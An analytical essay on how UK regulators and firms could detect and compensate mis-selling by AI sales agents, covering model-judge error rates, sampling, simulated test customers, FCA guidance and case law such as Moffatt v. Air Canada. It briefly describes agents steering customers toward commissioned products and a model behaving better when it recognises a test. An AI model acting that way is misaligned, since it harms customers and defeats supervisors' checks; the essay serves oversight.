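This calculation is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. An analyst who thinks the rate is 2.2% when it is really 2% will estimate that 0.27% of conversations are mis-sales, about half the true figure. An error in the catch rate matters less. Assuming 80% when it is really 90% gives an estimate of 0.56%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 2% to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to grade nearly 19,000 honest conversations.

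Having people check a random sample of the flagged conversations is cheaper. If they grade 1,000 and find 184 mis-sales, the full set of flagged conversations probably contains between 3,900 and 5,100. Dividing by the 90% catch rate gives a total of 4,300 to 5,600, or 0.43% to 0.56% of all conversations. The analyst no longer needs the false-alarm rate, but still needs the catch rate, which depends on how many mis-sales the judge missed.

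The 500 missed mis-sales are hard to find because they are scattered among 975,600 unflagged conversations, about one in every 1,950. If people read 1,000 of these conversations at random, there is a 60% chance that they find none. Even if they find none, the judge could have missed as many as 2,900. To find about 20, they would have to read 39,000 conversations, which would take 6,500 hours at ten minutes each.

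Reviewers can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from conversations that the judge almost flagged or whose customers later cancelled, then weighting the results to correct for this. They can also plant conversations known to contain a mis-sale. With 400 of these, they could measure a 90% catch rate to within three percentage points. But they can only plant the kinds of mis-selling they have thought of, so the judge may do worse on real conversations.

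### Sampling each version separately

An overall rate can hide a short period of very bad selling. Suppose 40,000 of the million conversations took place in the two weeks after the firm changed the agent's instructions, and 6% of these were mis-sales. If the rate in the other 960,000 was 0.27%, the overall rate would still be about 0.5%. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 40 conversations from those two weeks, with two or three mis-sales among them, too few to stand out.

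If reviewers instead draw 300 conversations from each combination of model version and instructions, they can expect to find about 18 mis-sales in the sample from the bad fortnight and about one in each of the others. The analyst then has to weight each group's rate by its total number of conversations to get an overall rate, as with the equal samples from motor lenders.

The firm therefore has to record which model version and instructions the agent used in every conversation. If the agent looks up products or remembers earlier conversations, the firm should also log what it retrieved, because the agent's recommendations can change without a new version of the model. The log also makes the fault easier to explain. If mis-sales rise on the day someone edits an instruction, the firm should investigate that edit first.

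### How accurate model judges are

A false-alarm rate of 2% may be optimistic. When Maier and colleagues compared model judges on the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the judge. The judges with the lowest and highest rates must have disagreed about at least 240 replies, so at least one of them was wrong about 120 or more, an error rate of at least 12%. It is also much easier to tell whether a reply recommends a particular flight than whether a pension transfer suits someone. If the judge in the example had wrongly flagged 12% of honest conversations, it would have flagged about 124,000 conversations in total, and fewer than 4% of them would have been mis-sales.

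A model judge's agreement with a firm's own staff is a poor measure of its accuracy. A judge that agreed perfectly with the Australian insurers' checkers would have missed the main problems in 26 of the 29 bad calls.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. In the example of a million conversations, a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time. Firms should report both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate for each kind of mis-selling, because a judge may detect false statements well but often miss that the agent never asked about debts.

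To measure these rates, at least two trained people should grade each test conversation independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. The supervisor should keep some of these conversations secret so a developer cannot adjust the judge to them. The firm needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the sales agent or the judge, since a new agent may mislead customers in ways the old one did not.

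### Test customers by the thousand

Anagol and colleagues sent trained testers on 557 visits to Indian insurance agents. With an AI agent, a supervisor could run thousands of conversations in a day by having another language model play the customers, and then repeat them with the commercial incentive removed. An outside tester can change only what the customer says, so to remove the incentive, the supervisor needs the firm to run a copy of its agent without the passage about commission in its instructions.

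Both kinds of test are worth running. Tests through the public website show how the agent treats customers, and tests on the copy, with and without the incentive, show how much of that treatment the incentive causes. If the copy with the incentive left in still treats customers better than the public agent does, the firm may have supplied the wrong version.

Detecting rare mis-selling requires very large tests. Suppose the incentive raises the rate of mis-selling from 0.3% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the supervisor needs about 15,600 conversations with the incentive and as many without it, if the grading is perfect. With the judge from the example and nobody checking its flags, the supervisor needs about 116,000 of each, because false alarms hide most of the difference. People therefore need to check the flagged conversations, or the supervisor should concentrate on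 situations in which mis-selling is more common.

The tester also has to make sure the agent is working normally. When Liu tried using Llama to write the travel agent's messages, more than 80% contained internal identification codes. A traveller might reject such a message because it looked broken, which would make the agent seem less manipulative than a properly working one.

Personalisation limits how much supervisors can prove with test customers. A bank's agent may see years of a customer's transactions, whereas a test customer has no history unless the bank creates one. Supervisors also can't test every kind of customer, because ten characteristics with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations. They could start with the customers from whom the firm would gain most by selling the wrong product, such as people with large pensions or expensive debts.

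Test results also go out of date. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable available) between the start of the Review in late 2025 and its publication in July 2026. Changing an agent's instructions or products can matter as much as changing its model. Running the same tests after every change would catch many problems, but a firm that relies only on them may end up with an agent that does well only in the test conversations.

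A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Test customers often describe their finances too neatly, repeat one another's wording or have empty accounts. Supervisors can check for this by comparing test conversations with real ones from similar customers. If human reviewers find mis-sales in 0.1% of the tests and 0.5% of the real conversations, the tests understate mis-selling. The model might have recognised them, or the simulated customers might have been too unlike real people. In either case, the supervisor should rely on the real conversations and make the tests more realistic, for example by reusing real customers' opening messages with the personal details changed.

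### Engineers, prompts and targets

Sales staff gave the clearest early warning at Wells Fargo, and supervisors lose that source when an AI agent replaces them. In 2009 the bank had roughly one hotline case about sales for every 150 branch employees. At the same rate, a team of 40 people running an AI agent would make about one report every four years. The comparison is rough, because engineers know different things from branch staff and may be more or less willing to report them.

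An engineer's report, however, could be far more informative than a branch employee's, because an engineer may know that an instruction applied to every customer and may have a copy of it. Compliance staff may know that the firm launched the agent despite bad test results. Staff who take over conversations from the agent may hear from customers who misunderstood what they had bought. Supervisors should make sure that all these people, including those who work for the company that supplied the model, know how to contact them.

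A supervisor can also inspect an AI agent's equivalent of a pay scheme, which includes its system prompt, the results its developers rewarded in training, and the sales targets of the managers who decide whether to change the agent. A product manager whose bonus depends on sales could approve a version that sells more but misleads more customers. Payments from product suppliers matter too. Mills warns that paid placement and preferential routing, in which an AI service sends customers to favoured firms, could become established before regulators can oversee them.

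The FSA could identify risky pay schemes without listening to every sale because people respond to money in fairly predictable ways. Language models are less predictable. In the flight experiments, telling GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest made it recommend the more expensive sponsored flight more often. A supervisor who read that prompt without testing the model would have expected the opposite effect.

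An agent can be biased even if its prompt does not mention commission. If a developer rewarded sales during training, the effect is in the model itself and cannot be read from its instructions. Liu also notes that travel companies write internal rules, such as not mentioning higher-commission products first, but outsiders cannot audit these rules, and they can stop working unnoticed when the model changes. Prompts and training records are therefore most useful for choosing what to test.

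### What the FCA expects and what it can demand

The Mills Review, published in July 2026, proposed no special rules for AI, and its recommendations do not bind firms. It concluded that the existing framework was sound, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But it called for firms to prove those outcomes through continuous monitoring instead of testing a system once, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). According to Freshfields' summary, the Review also said firms should be able to reconstruct the basis for an AI system's answer.

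This fits the evidence from the seven cases, since most of the harm came from selling that continued for years. But a firm could continuously monitor the agent's response times and customer satisfaction and learn nothing about mis-selling. The consultancy Jaywing objects that the Review gives limited guidance on what evidence would be acceptable in a highly automated system. The FCA could answer much of this objection by asking for the judge's error rates, the rate of mis-sales for each version and the results of tests with the incentive removed.

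The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its work with firms that were testing AI. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The same month, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expected a crackdown on failings in the use of AI that the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. These failings could include many things besides mis-selling, so the figure does not show how many firms had harmed customers.

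The FCA's expectations for AI agents followed on 24 November. Albu reports that the FCA makes firms responsible for systems they buy and expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and how they would control it in real time. Firms must also monitor what happens to customers and put problems right, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). In separate guidance, the FCA tells consumers that they can approve each transaction themselves or let an agent act within preset limits.

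Those limits protect people from an agent that spends too much or acts without permission, but not from bad advice. Approving a pension transfer doesn't protect a customer if the agent has described it misleadingly, just as agreeing to their transfers didn't protect the British steelworkers.

The FCA can already examine a regulated firm in detail, and a skilled person review could cover the agent's prompts, conversation logs and launch tests. The FCA may find it harder to get records from the company that trained the model, if that company is not regulated. The Review suggests that the FCA consider asking the government for wider powers, including under the regime for critical third parties (suppliers on which the financial system depends). That regime currently covers only systemic problems, Freshfields reports, and might not cover an agent that recommends unsuitable insurance. Meanwhile,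 regulated firms could insist on access to testing and training records in their contracts with suppliers, though a small firm may have little bargaining power with a large AI company.

Whether the FCA can supervise a general-purpose chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. A business that gives financial advice or arranges credit may need authorisation, even if it describes itself as a technology provider. But a chatbot can influence what people buy without clearly doing either. The Review recommended that the FCA start examining this problem within three to six months. The FCA has warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

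European Union law is more explicit about manipulation in some respects. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, prohibits designs that materially distort people's ability to make free and informed decisions, but Liu points out that it specifies no test for such distortion. A British supervisor can start from whether the customer got a good outcome, which may be easier to establish than whether a sentence distorted a decision. Neither approach sets a numerical threshold for when an agent is unacceptable.

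The FCA also plans to use AI to automate more of its own supervision, analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Under the Review, the FCA's AI would recommend and prepare actions, but people would make the decisions. Faster analysis is useful only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. It would not have helped much at Wells Fargo, where examiners already had enough information to justify a closer look.

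### Reading conversations without exposing customers

People tell a financial adviser about their debts, illnesses and divorces, and many would not want a supervisor or a stranger at the firm to read about them. In consumer research for the Mills Review, 68% of people were concerned about misuse of their data and 67% about a lack of protection, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. Deleting all conversations would prevent their misuse but leave customers less protected, because they could not later prove what the agent had told them.

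Most of the analysis can be done without anyone outside the firm seeing the text. A model judge can run on the firm's own computers and reduce each conversation to a few facts, such as the product, the customer's age band and whether the agent mentioned the exclusions. The supervisor receives only totals for groups of, say, at least 50 customers. Adding a small random number to each total makes it harder to work out whether a particular person is included. An error of ten would make a total of 12 almost useless but would hardly affect a total of 5,000.

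People still need to read some conversations to check the judge. The firm can remove names and account numbers first, restrict access and log every conversation a reviewer opens. Removing more than that can destroy the evidence, because a reviewer needs to know a customer's health, savings and income to tell whether a pension transfer was suitable. Those details may identify a steelworker in a small town even without a name. Leaving small groups out of published totals can also hide harm to people with unusual needs, such as the man with Down syndrome whom Freedom Insurance sold three kinds of cover. A few authorised reviewers should still read these groups' conversations.

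### Paying for the checks

Suppose a model can grade a conversation for a penny and a human reviewer costs £40 an hour. Grading the million conversations in the example would cost £10,000, and having people read all 24,400 flagged ones at ten minutes each would cost about £163,000, for a combined cost of roughly 17p per conversation. Having people read the whole million would cost about £6.7 million. These prices are invented, but human time will probably remain the largest expense.

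Small firms have a better objection, because they could not afford to have people grade thousands of conversations just to measure the judge's accuracy. An adviser whose agent holds 2,000 conversations a year would have only about 49 flagged, which someone could read in a day. But it would have only about ten mis-sales, too few to estimate a reliable rate. A supplier could test the judge once for all its customers, and a supervisor could pool results from firms using the same agent, though each firm would still have to check its own instructions and products.

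Many larger firms are not ready either. Jaywing says most lenders are split between data scientists who want to run live AI and validation teams whose procedures require approval at a single point in time. It expects most of the market to be unable to monitor AI continuously until the two groups agree on a standard. This is a stronger reason to phase in the requirements than to let firms launch agents they cannot monitor. Regulators could phase them in as Mills proposes for the flow of data to the FCA, starting with the biggest risks.

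### Firms grading their own agents

Lloyds and several Australian insurers failed to recognise some of their own bad sales. A firm that chooses its own judge, writes the marking rules and reports the result could easily make the same mistake with AI, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

But the firm also has the conversations and knows its products, so it makes sense for it to do most of the grading. The supervisor can check that grading by redoing a small random sample. Suppose the firm reports that only 5% of its 24,400 flagged conversations were mis-sales, when the true share is 18%. In a random sample of 200, the supervisor should find about 36 mis-sales, not the 10 implied by the firm's figure. A gap that wide would justify regrading many more at the firm's expense. The supervisor should also send the judge some conversations of its own, because a firm can make its flags look accurate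 by flagging only the most obvious cases.

None of this works if the firm leaves conversations out of the log. The supervisor can compare the log with sales and payment records to look for purchases with no logged conversation. A missing conversation that ended without a sale would be harder to notice, such as one where the agent talked someone out of cheaper cover they needed. Test customers can help here, because the supervisor knows which conversations they had and can check whether each one is in the log.

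## Compensating customers when an AI agent did the selling

Once a supervisor has found mis-selling, someone has to decide which customers to include, who reviews their sales, what each side must prove, how to calculate the loss and who pays. If a firm has kept complete logs, finding the affected customers is much easier with an AI agent than with human sellers. Calculating their losses is still difficult because, although the firm can reproduce what its agent did, it can't know what each customer would have done otherwise.

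### Searching by version, instruction and date

Suppose an insurer adds a sentence about commission to its agent's instructions on 3 March and removes it on 17 March. Everyone who spoke to the agent while that sentence was in place may have received worse advice, and a search of the log can list them in minutes. In the earlier example of a bad fortnight, the search would return 40,000 conversations, about 2,400 of them mis-sales. The insurer could sort the list by what each customer bought. It should keep people who bought nothing on the list, because the agent may have talked some of them out of cheaper cover they needed.

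The date of a conversation is not enough to identify which version of the agent a customer spoke to. Firms often try a change on a fraction of their customers first, so two people who used the agent on the same afternoon may have spoken to different versions.

A firm with a full list has little reason to exclude a group of customers before anyone has checked the sales made to them. The larger businesses that bought interest-rate hedges were excluded in this way. The firm can also pay existing customers directly, so claims companies can't take a share of the compensation.

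Finding the customers who are owed compensation will be harder when customers use their own AI assistants to buy products. Consumer research for the Mills Review suggests that about 20% of British consumers, or 11 million adults, are likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set, according to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*. If such an assistant buys the wrong insurance, the assistant's provider has the record of the conversation and the insurer has the record of the sale. Unless the two records share a reference number, both companies may be unable to tell which customers the assistant misled.

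### One decision for thousands of sales

The firm should supply the evidence, but because it owes the money, an independent reviewer should write the rules for judging cases and make the decisions. This review can be quicker when an AI agent repeated the same fault. If the agent told customers that an accident policy also covered illness, the reviewer has to establish only once that this was false, and can then search for every conversation in which the agent said it. Steering customers towards a product takes more work to review because the agent may word it differently for each customer.

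A language model can do much of the sorting, but it should not be the model that did the selling, because that model might accept its own mistakes. Customers who disagree with the result also need somewhere to appeal, such as the ombudsman.

### What customers have had to prove in court

A customer who sues alone has to prove much more. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after travelling, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied within days and spent months arguing with the airline.

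Under *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer claiming negligent misrepresentation must show that the business owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement. They must also show that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

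The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the bad advice. They appear to be C$20 too low, because the tribunal made two C$10 mistakes when adding up the fares. Such mistakes are possible even with two plane tickets, so a firm paying thousands of people should let outsiders check its calculations.

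Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the C$380 each way that Moffatt said an employee had quoted. It assumed the airline would have supplied any evidence that helped its case. A redress scheme could make the same assumption about a firm that has lost its agent's instructions or conversations. In the British motor finance review, by contrast, missing documents made undisclosed ties between dealers and lenders look less common.

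Two German courts have since held businesses responsible for what their AI systems told people. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. Its chatbot had falsely described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court, like the Canadian tribunal, refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. Aesthetify said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate material. The court replied that Aesthetify could control the chatbot, as it had shown by correcting it after the complaint. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

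The other case concerned the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that these summaries are Google's own content, so Google is directly liable when false claims in them damage a business. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that the judges distinguished the summaries from ordinary search results. Google said that the case concerned isolated errors and that it would challenge the ruling, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026).

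Neither German case led to compensation for a customer. The Hamm court banned the false claims and awarded the consumer association that sued €260 to cover the cost of its warning letter. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision as of June 2026.

Moffatt won partly because the chatbot's statement was plainly wrong and Moffatt had a screenshot of it. Most customers will not take screenshots, so firms should send them a copy of the conversation. Even with a copy, a customer would struggle to win a claim like Moffatt's if the agent had described an expensive policy accurately but failed to recommend a cheaper one. A redress scheme could instead assess whether the policy suited the customer and whether the agent's incentive affected the recommendation.

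### Re-running the advice without the incentive

A reviewer can work out the loss from an unsuitable policy by comparing it with a suitable one, without re-running the agent. An agent can give bad advice even without a sales incentive, so if a re-run with the incentive removed produces the same recommendation, the policy may still be unsuitable.

Re-running is more useful when both policies were suitable and the incentive may have led the agent to recommend the more expensive one. As in the tests described earlier, the firm deletes the passage about commission and replays the conversation. One replay proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the firm replays a conversation 100 times and the agent recommends the cheaper policy in 30 of them, then without the incentive this customer would have had roughly a 30% chance of being recommended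 that policy, give or take 9 percentage points.

The firm also needs 100 replays with the passage left in. If the agent recommends the expensive policy every time, the incentive accounts for all 30 changes. If it does so only 90 times, ordinary variation accounts for some of the changes. In that case, about 70 of every 90 customers who received the expensive recommendation would have received it anyway, so the incentive changed the recommendation for the other 20, or 22%. This assumes that the incentive never pushes the agent towards the cheaper policy. Without that assumption, the share could be as high as 33%.

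Now suppose 1,000 customers bought the expensive policy, at an extra cost of £1,000 each, and the agent always recommends it when the incentive is present. The firm could pay everyone a share of the £1,000 that matches their re-runs. Or it could pay the full £1,000, but only to customers whose recommendation changed in more than half of the re-runs. The results depend on how well the re-runs separate one customer from another:

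| | All 1,000 customers change in 30 of 100 re-runs | 250 change in 90 of 100, and 750 in 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers harmed | About 300 | About 300 |
| Their total loss | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| **Paying everyone a share** | | |
| Payment to each customer | £300 | £900 or £100 |
| Total cost | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| **Paying only likely victims in full** | | |
| Total cost | £0 | £250,000 |
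| Harmed customers who get nothing | About 300 | About 75 |

Suppose the outcome changes in 30 of 100 re-runs for each of 1,000 customers, and each customer harmed by the firm's incentive lost £1,000. If the firm compensates only customers whose outcome changes in more than half of the re-runs, it pays nobody and keeps the £300,000 that its incentive cost them. A firm could exploit this rule by steering each customer just weakly enough to stay below half. Paying every customer 30% of £1,000 removes that loophole, but the 300 people who lost £1,000 get only £300 each, and the 700 who lost nothing get the same amount.

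The firm could combine the two methods by paying in full the customers whose re-runs are close to unanimous and paying shares to everyone else. For the customers in the last column, this would cost £325,000. The firm would slightly overpay in total, but most of the people harmed would get all their money back and everyone would get something.

### Why the estimate may be wrong

The customer's side of the conversation is the hardest part to reproduce. If the agent asks a different question in the re-run, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. The firm can keep the original conversation and re-run only the final recommendation, but the incentive may already have influenced the agent's earlier questions. For example, a travel agent may never have asked about budget. Another language model can play the customer in a full re-run, but it may not answer as the real customer would have.

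Nobody can re-run the customer's decision either. If one customer in five would have bought the expensive policy whatever the agent recommended, the £300 payment should fall to £240. The firm could ask customers what they would have done, but customers would know that money depended on their answer. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at full price, because Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares beforehand and persistently sought the refund afterwards. Most insurance customers will have left no such evidence.

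The agent may also be unavailable, because a supplier can withdraw a model a year after the sale. Its replacement might change the recommendation in 10 re-runs or in 60. Firms that use open-weight models can avoid this by storing a copy. If a developer trained the model on sales results, deleting the commission passage does not undo that training, so the firm also needs a version from before the training.

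Because of these problems, re-runs are better for estimating what a fault cost a large group than for deciding what one person lost. Many random errors cancel out across thousands of customers, but a replacement model or an unrealistic simulated customer could bias every result in the same direction. A reviewer can test for this by re-running conversations with the original instructions and checking whether the agent's recommendations match those recorded in the log. If they usually don't, the firm should use a standard formula instead, as the FCA did for car loans.

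### What to keep, and for how long

To rerun a sale with the agent, a firm needs the log described earlier, which covers the conversation, the model version, the instructions and whatever the agent looked up. It also needs the settings that control how much the model's answers vary, and the products, prices and commission rates on the day of the sale. A cheaper policy available then may no longer exist six months later, and an agent working from the current list could not recommend it.

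The Mills Review proposed no special rules for AI, so firms' existing duties govern these records. It also called for firms to be able to reconstruct an AI system's answers, but that call is not binding. Freeths warns that firms may find it harder to trace the source of an error, or to show how a decision was reached and that they took reasonable steps. A firm with orderly sales files could still not know which instructions the agent was following.

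A sensible minimum would be to keep the records for as long as the customer has the product, plus several years for complaints. A pension transfer at 52 may not cause visible hardship until the customer retires at 65. The motor finance scheme covers loans from as far back as 2007, and many of the older files were incomplete.

Storing conversations would cost firms little. A conversation of 3,000 words takes up about 20 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on an ordinary memory card. Privacy is a better reason to delete them sooner. After a year or two, firms could delete all but a random sample of the conversations that did not lead to a sale, though some people whom the agent had talked out of useful cover would then be impossible to trace.

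### The firm, the supplier and the bill

The customer should be able to claim from the firm that used the agent, without having to work out whether the agent's instructions or the underlying model caused the harm. This fits the FCA's position that regulated firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others. The FCA has also said it will use its powers against companies that provide regulated services without approval, partly so that consumers can get redress (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). But an unauthorised company may not have the money to compensate customers, even if the FCA stops it from operating.

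After compensating customers, the firm may want to recover some of the cost from its AI supplier. AB 316, a 2025 California law, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, they can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much others were at fault. The firm and its supplier can therefore still argue over how much each was to blame.

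*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that companies behind AI assistants owe users duties like those of a trustee, and divides these duties according to who controls the system. Whoever sets the training goals must set them loyally, and whoever monitors and revises the system must do so with care. Companies that share control share the duties. This is an ethical argument, not a statement of current law, and it fits assistants that people use over a long period better than a single conversation about insurance. It also leaves open who owes these duties when a firm runs an open-weight model itself.

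Re-running the agent could help to divide the compensation bill between the firm and the model's supplier. Suppose the agent recommends the expensive policy in 90 of 100 runs with the firm's full instructions, in 70 when the firm removes the passage about commission, and in 50 when it also replaces the model with the version from before the supplier's sales training. The commission passage and the training then account for 20 recommendations each, which suggests an equal split. The result could differ if the firm changed the model first, so the two companies should agree on a method before they know whom each method favours.

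Contracts may override this calculation. Suppose 50 insurers use the same model and each owes customers £2 million. If each insurer's contract caps the supplier's liability at £200,000, the supplier pays at most £10 million of the £100 million bill, even if its training of the model caused all the harm. Some of the insurers might fail. After the British Steel transfers, other financial firms had to pay a levy to cover compensation owed by insolvent advisers. A fault in a widely used model could bankrupt many small firms at once, and the firms that pay the levy might be using the same model.

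### Objections to paying

Firms can reasonably object to paying people who lost nothing. If everyone in the example received £300, 70% of the money would go to customers who had no loss. But the firm would pay no more in total than its incentive had cost customers, and under the alternative it would pay nothing. The objection is stronger against a scheme that pays everyone in full, which would cost the firm £1 million when customers had lost £300,000.

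A firm may also pass the cost on to other customers through higher prices. Competition limits this if only one firm is at fault, but not if its competitors all used the same model and face the same costs. Customers may also pay for the administration, which cost 42p for every pound of redress in the hedging review. Re-runs should be cheaper than having people investigate each sale. At an assumed 5p each, 200 re-runs for each of the 1,000 customers would cost £10,000, or about 3p per pound of compensation.

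The most serious objection is that liability could discourage firms from offering useful advice. UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, argues that regulators should not add rules for AI agents prematurely, to avoid slowing the development of beneficial uses. It was writing about regulation in general, but large compensation bills could have a similar effect, and people who cannot afford a human adviser would lose the most.

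Aesthetify's response to the complaint about its chatbot shows how this could happen. The company told the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. This stopped the false claims, but it may also have prevented the chatbot from telling patients about the real specialists the company had advertised on its website. An insurer worried about liability could similarly have its agent answer every hard question by telling the customer to read the policy.

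A redress scheme can reduce this risk by making firms pay for misleading or biased advice, but not for every recommendation that turns out badly. Firms can also cut their costs by catching faults early. If the insurer in the first example had noticed the problem after two days rather than fourteen, it would have had about 340 mis-sales to put right instead of 2,400.
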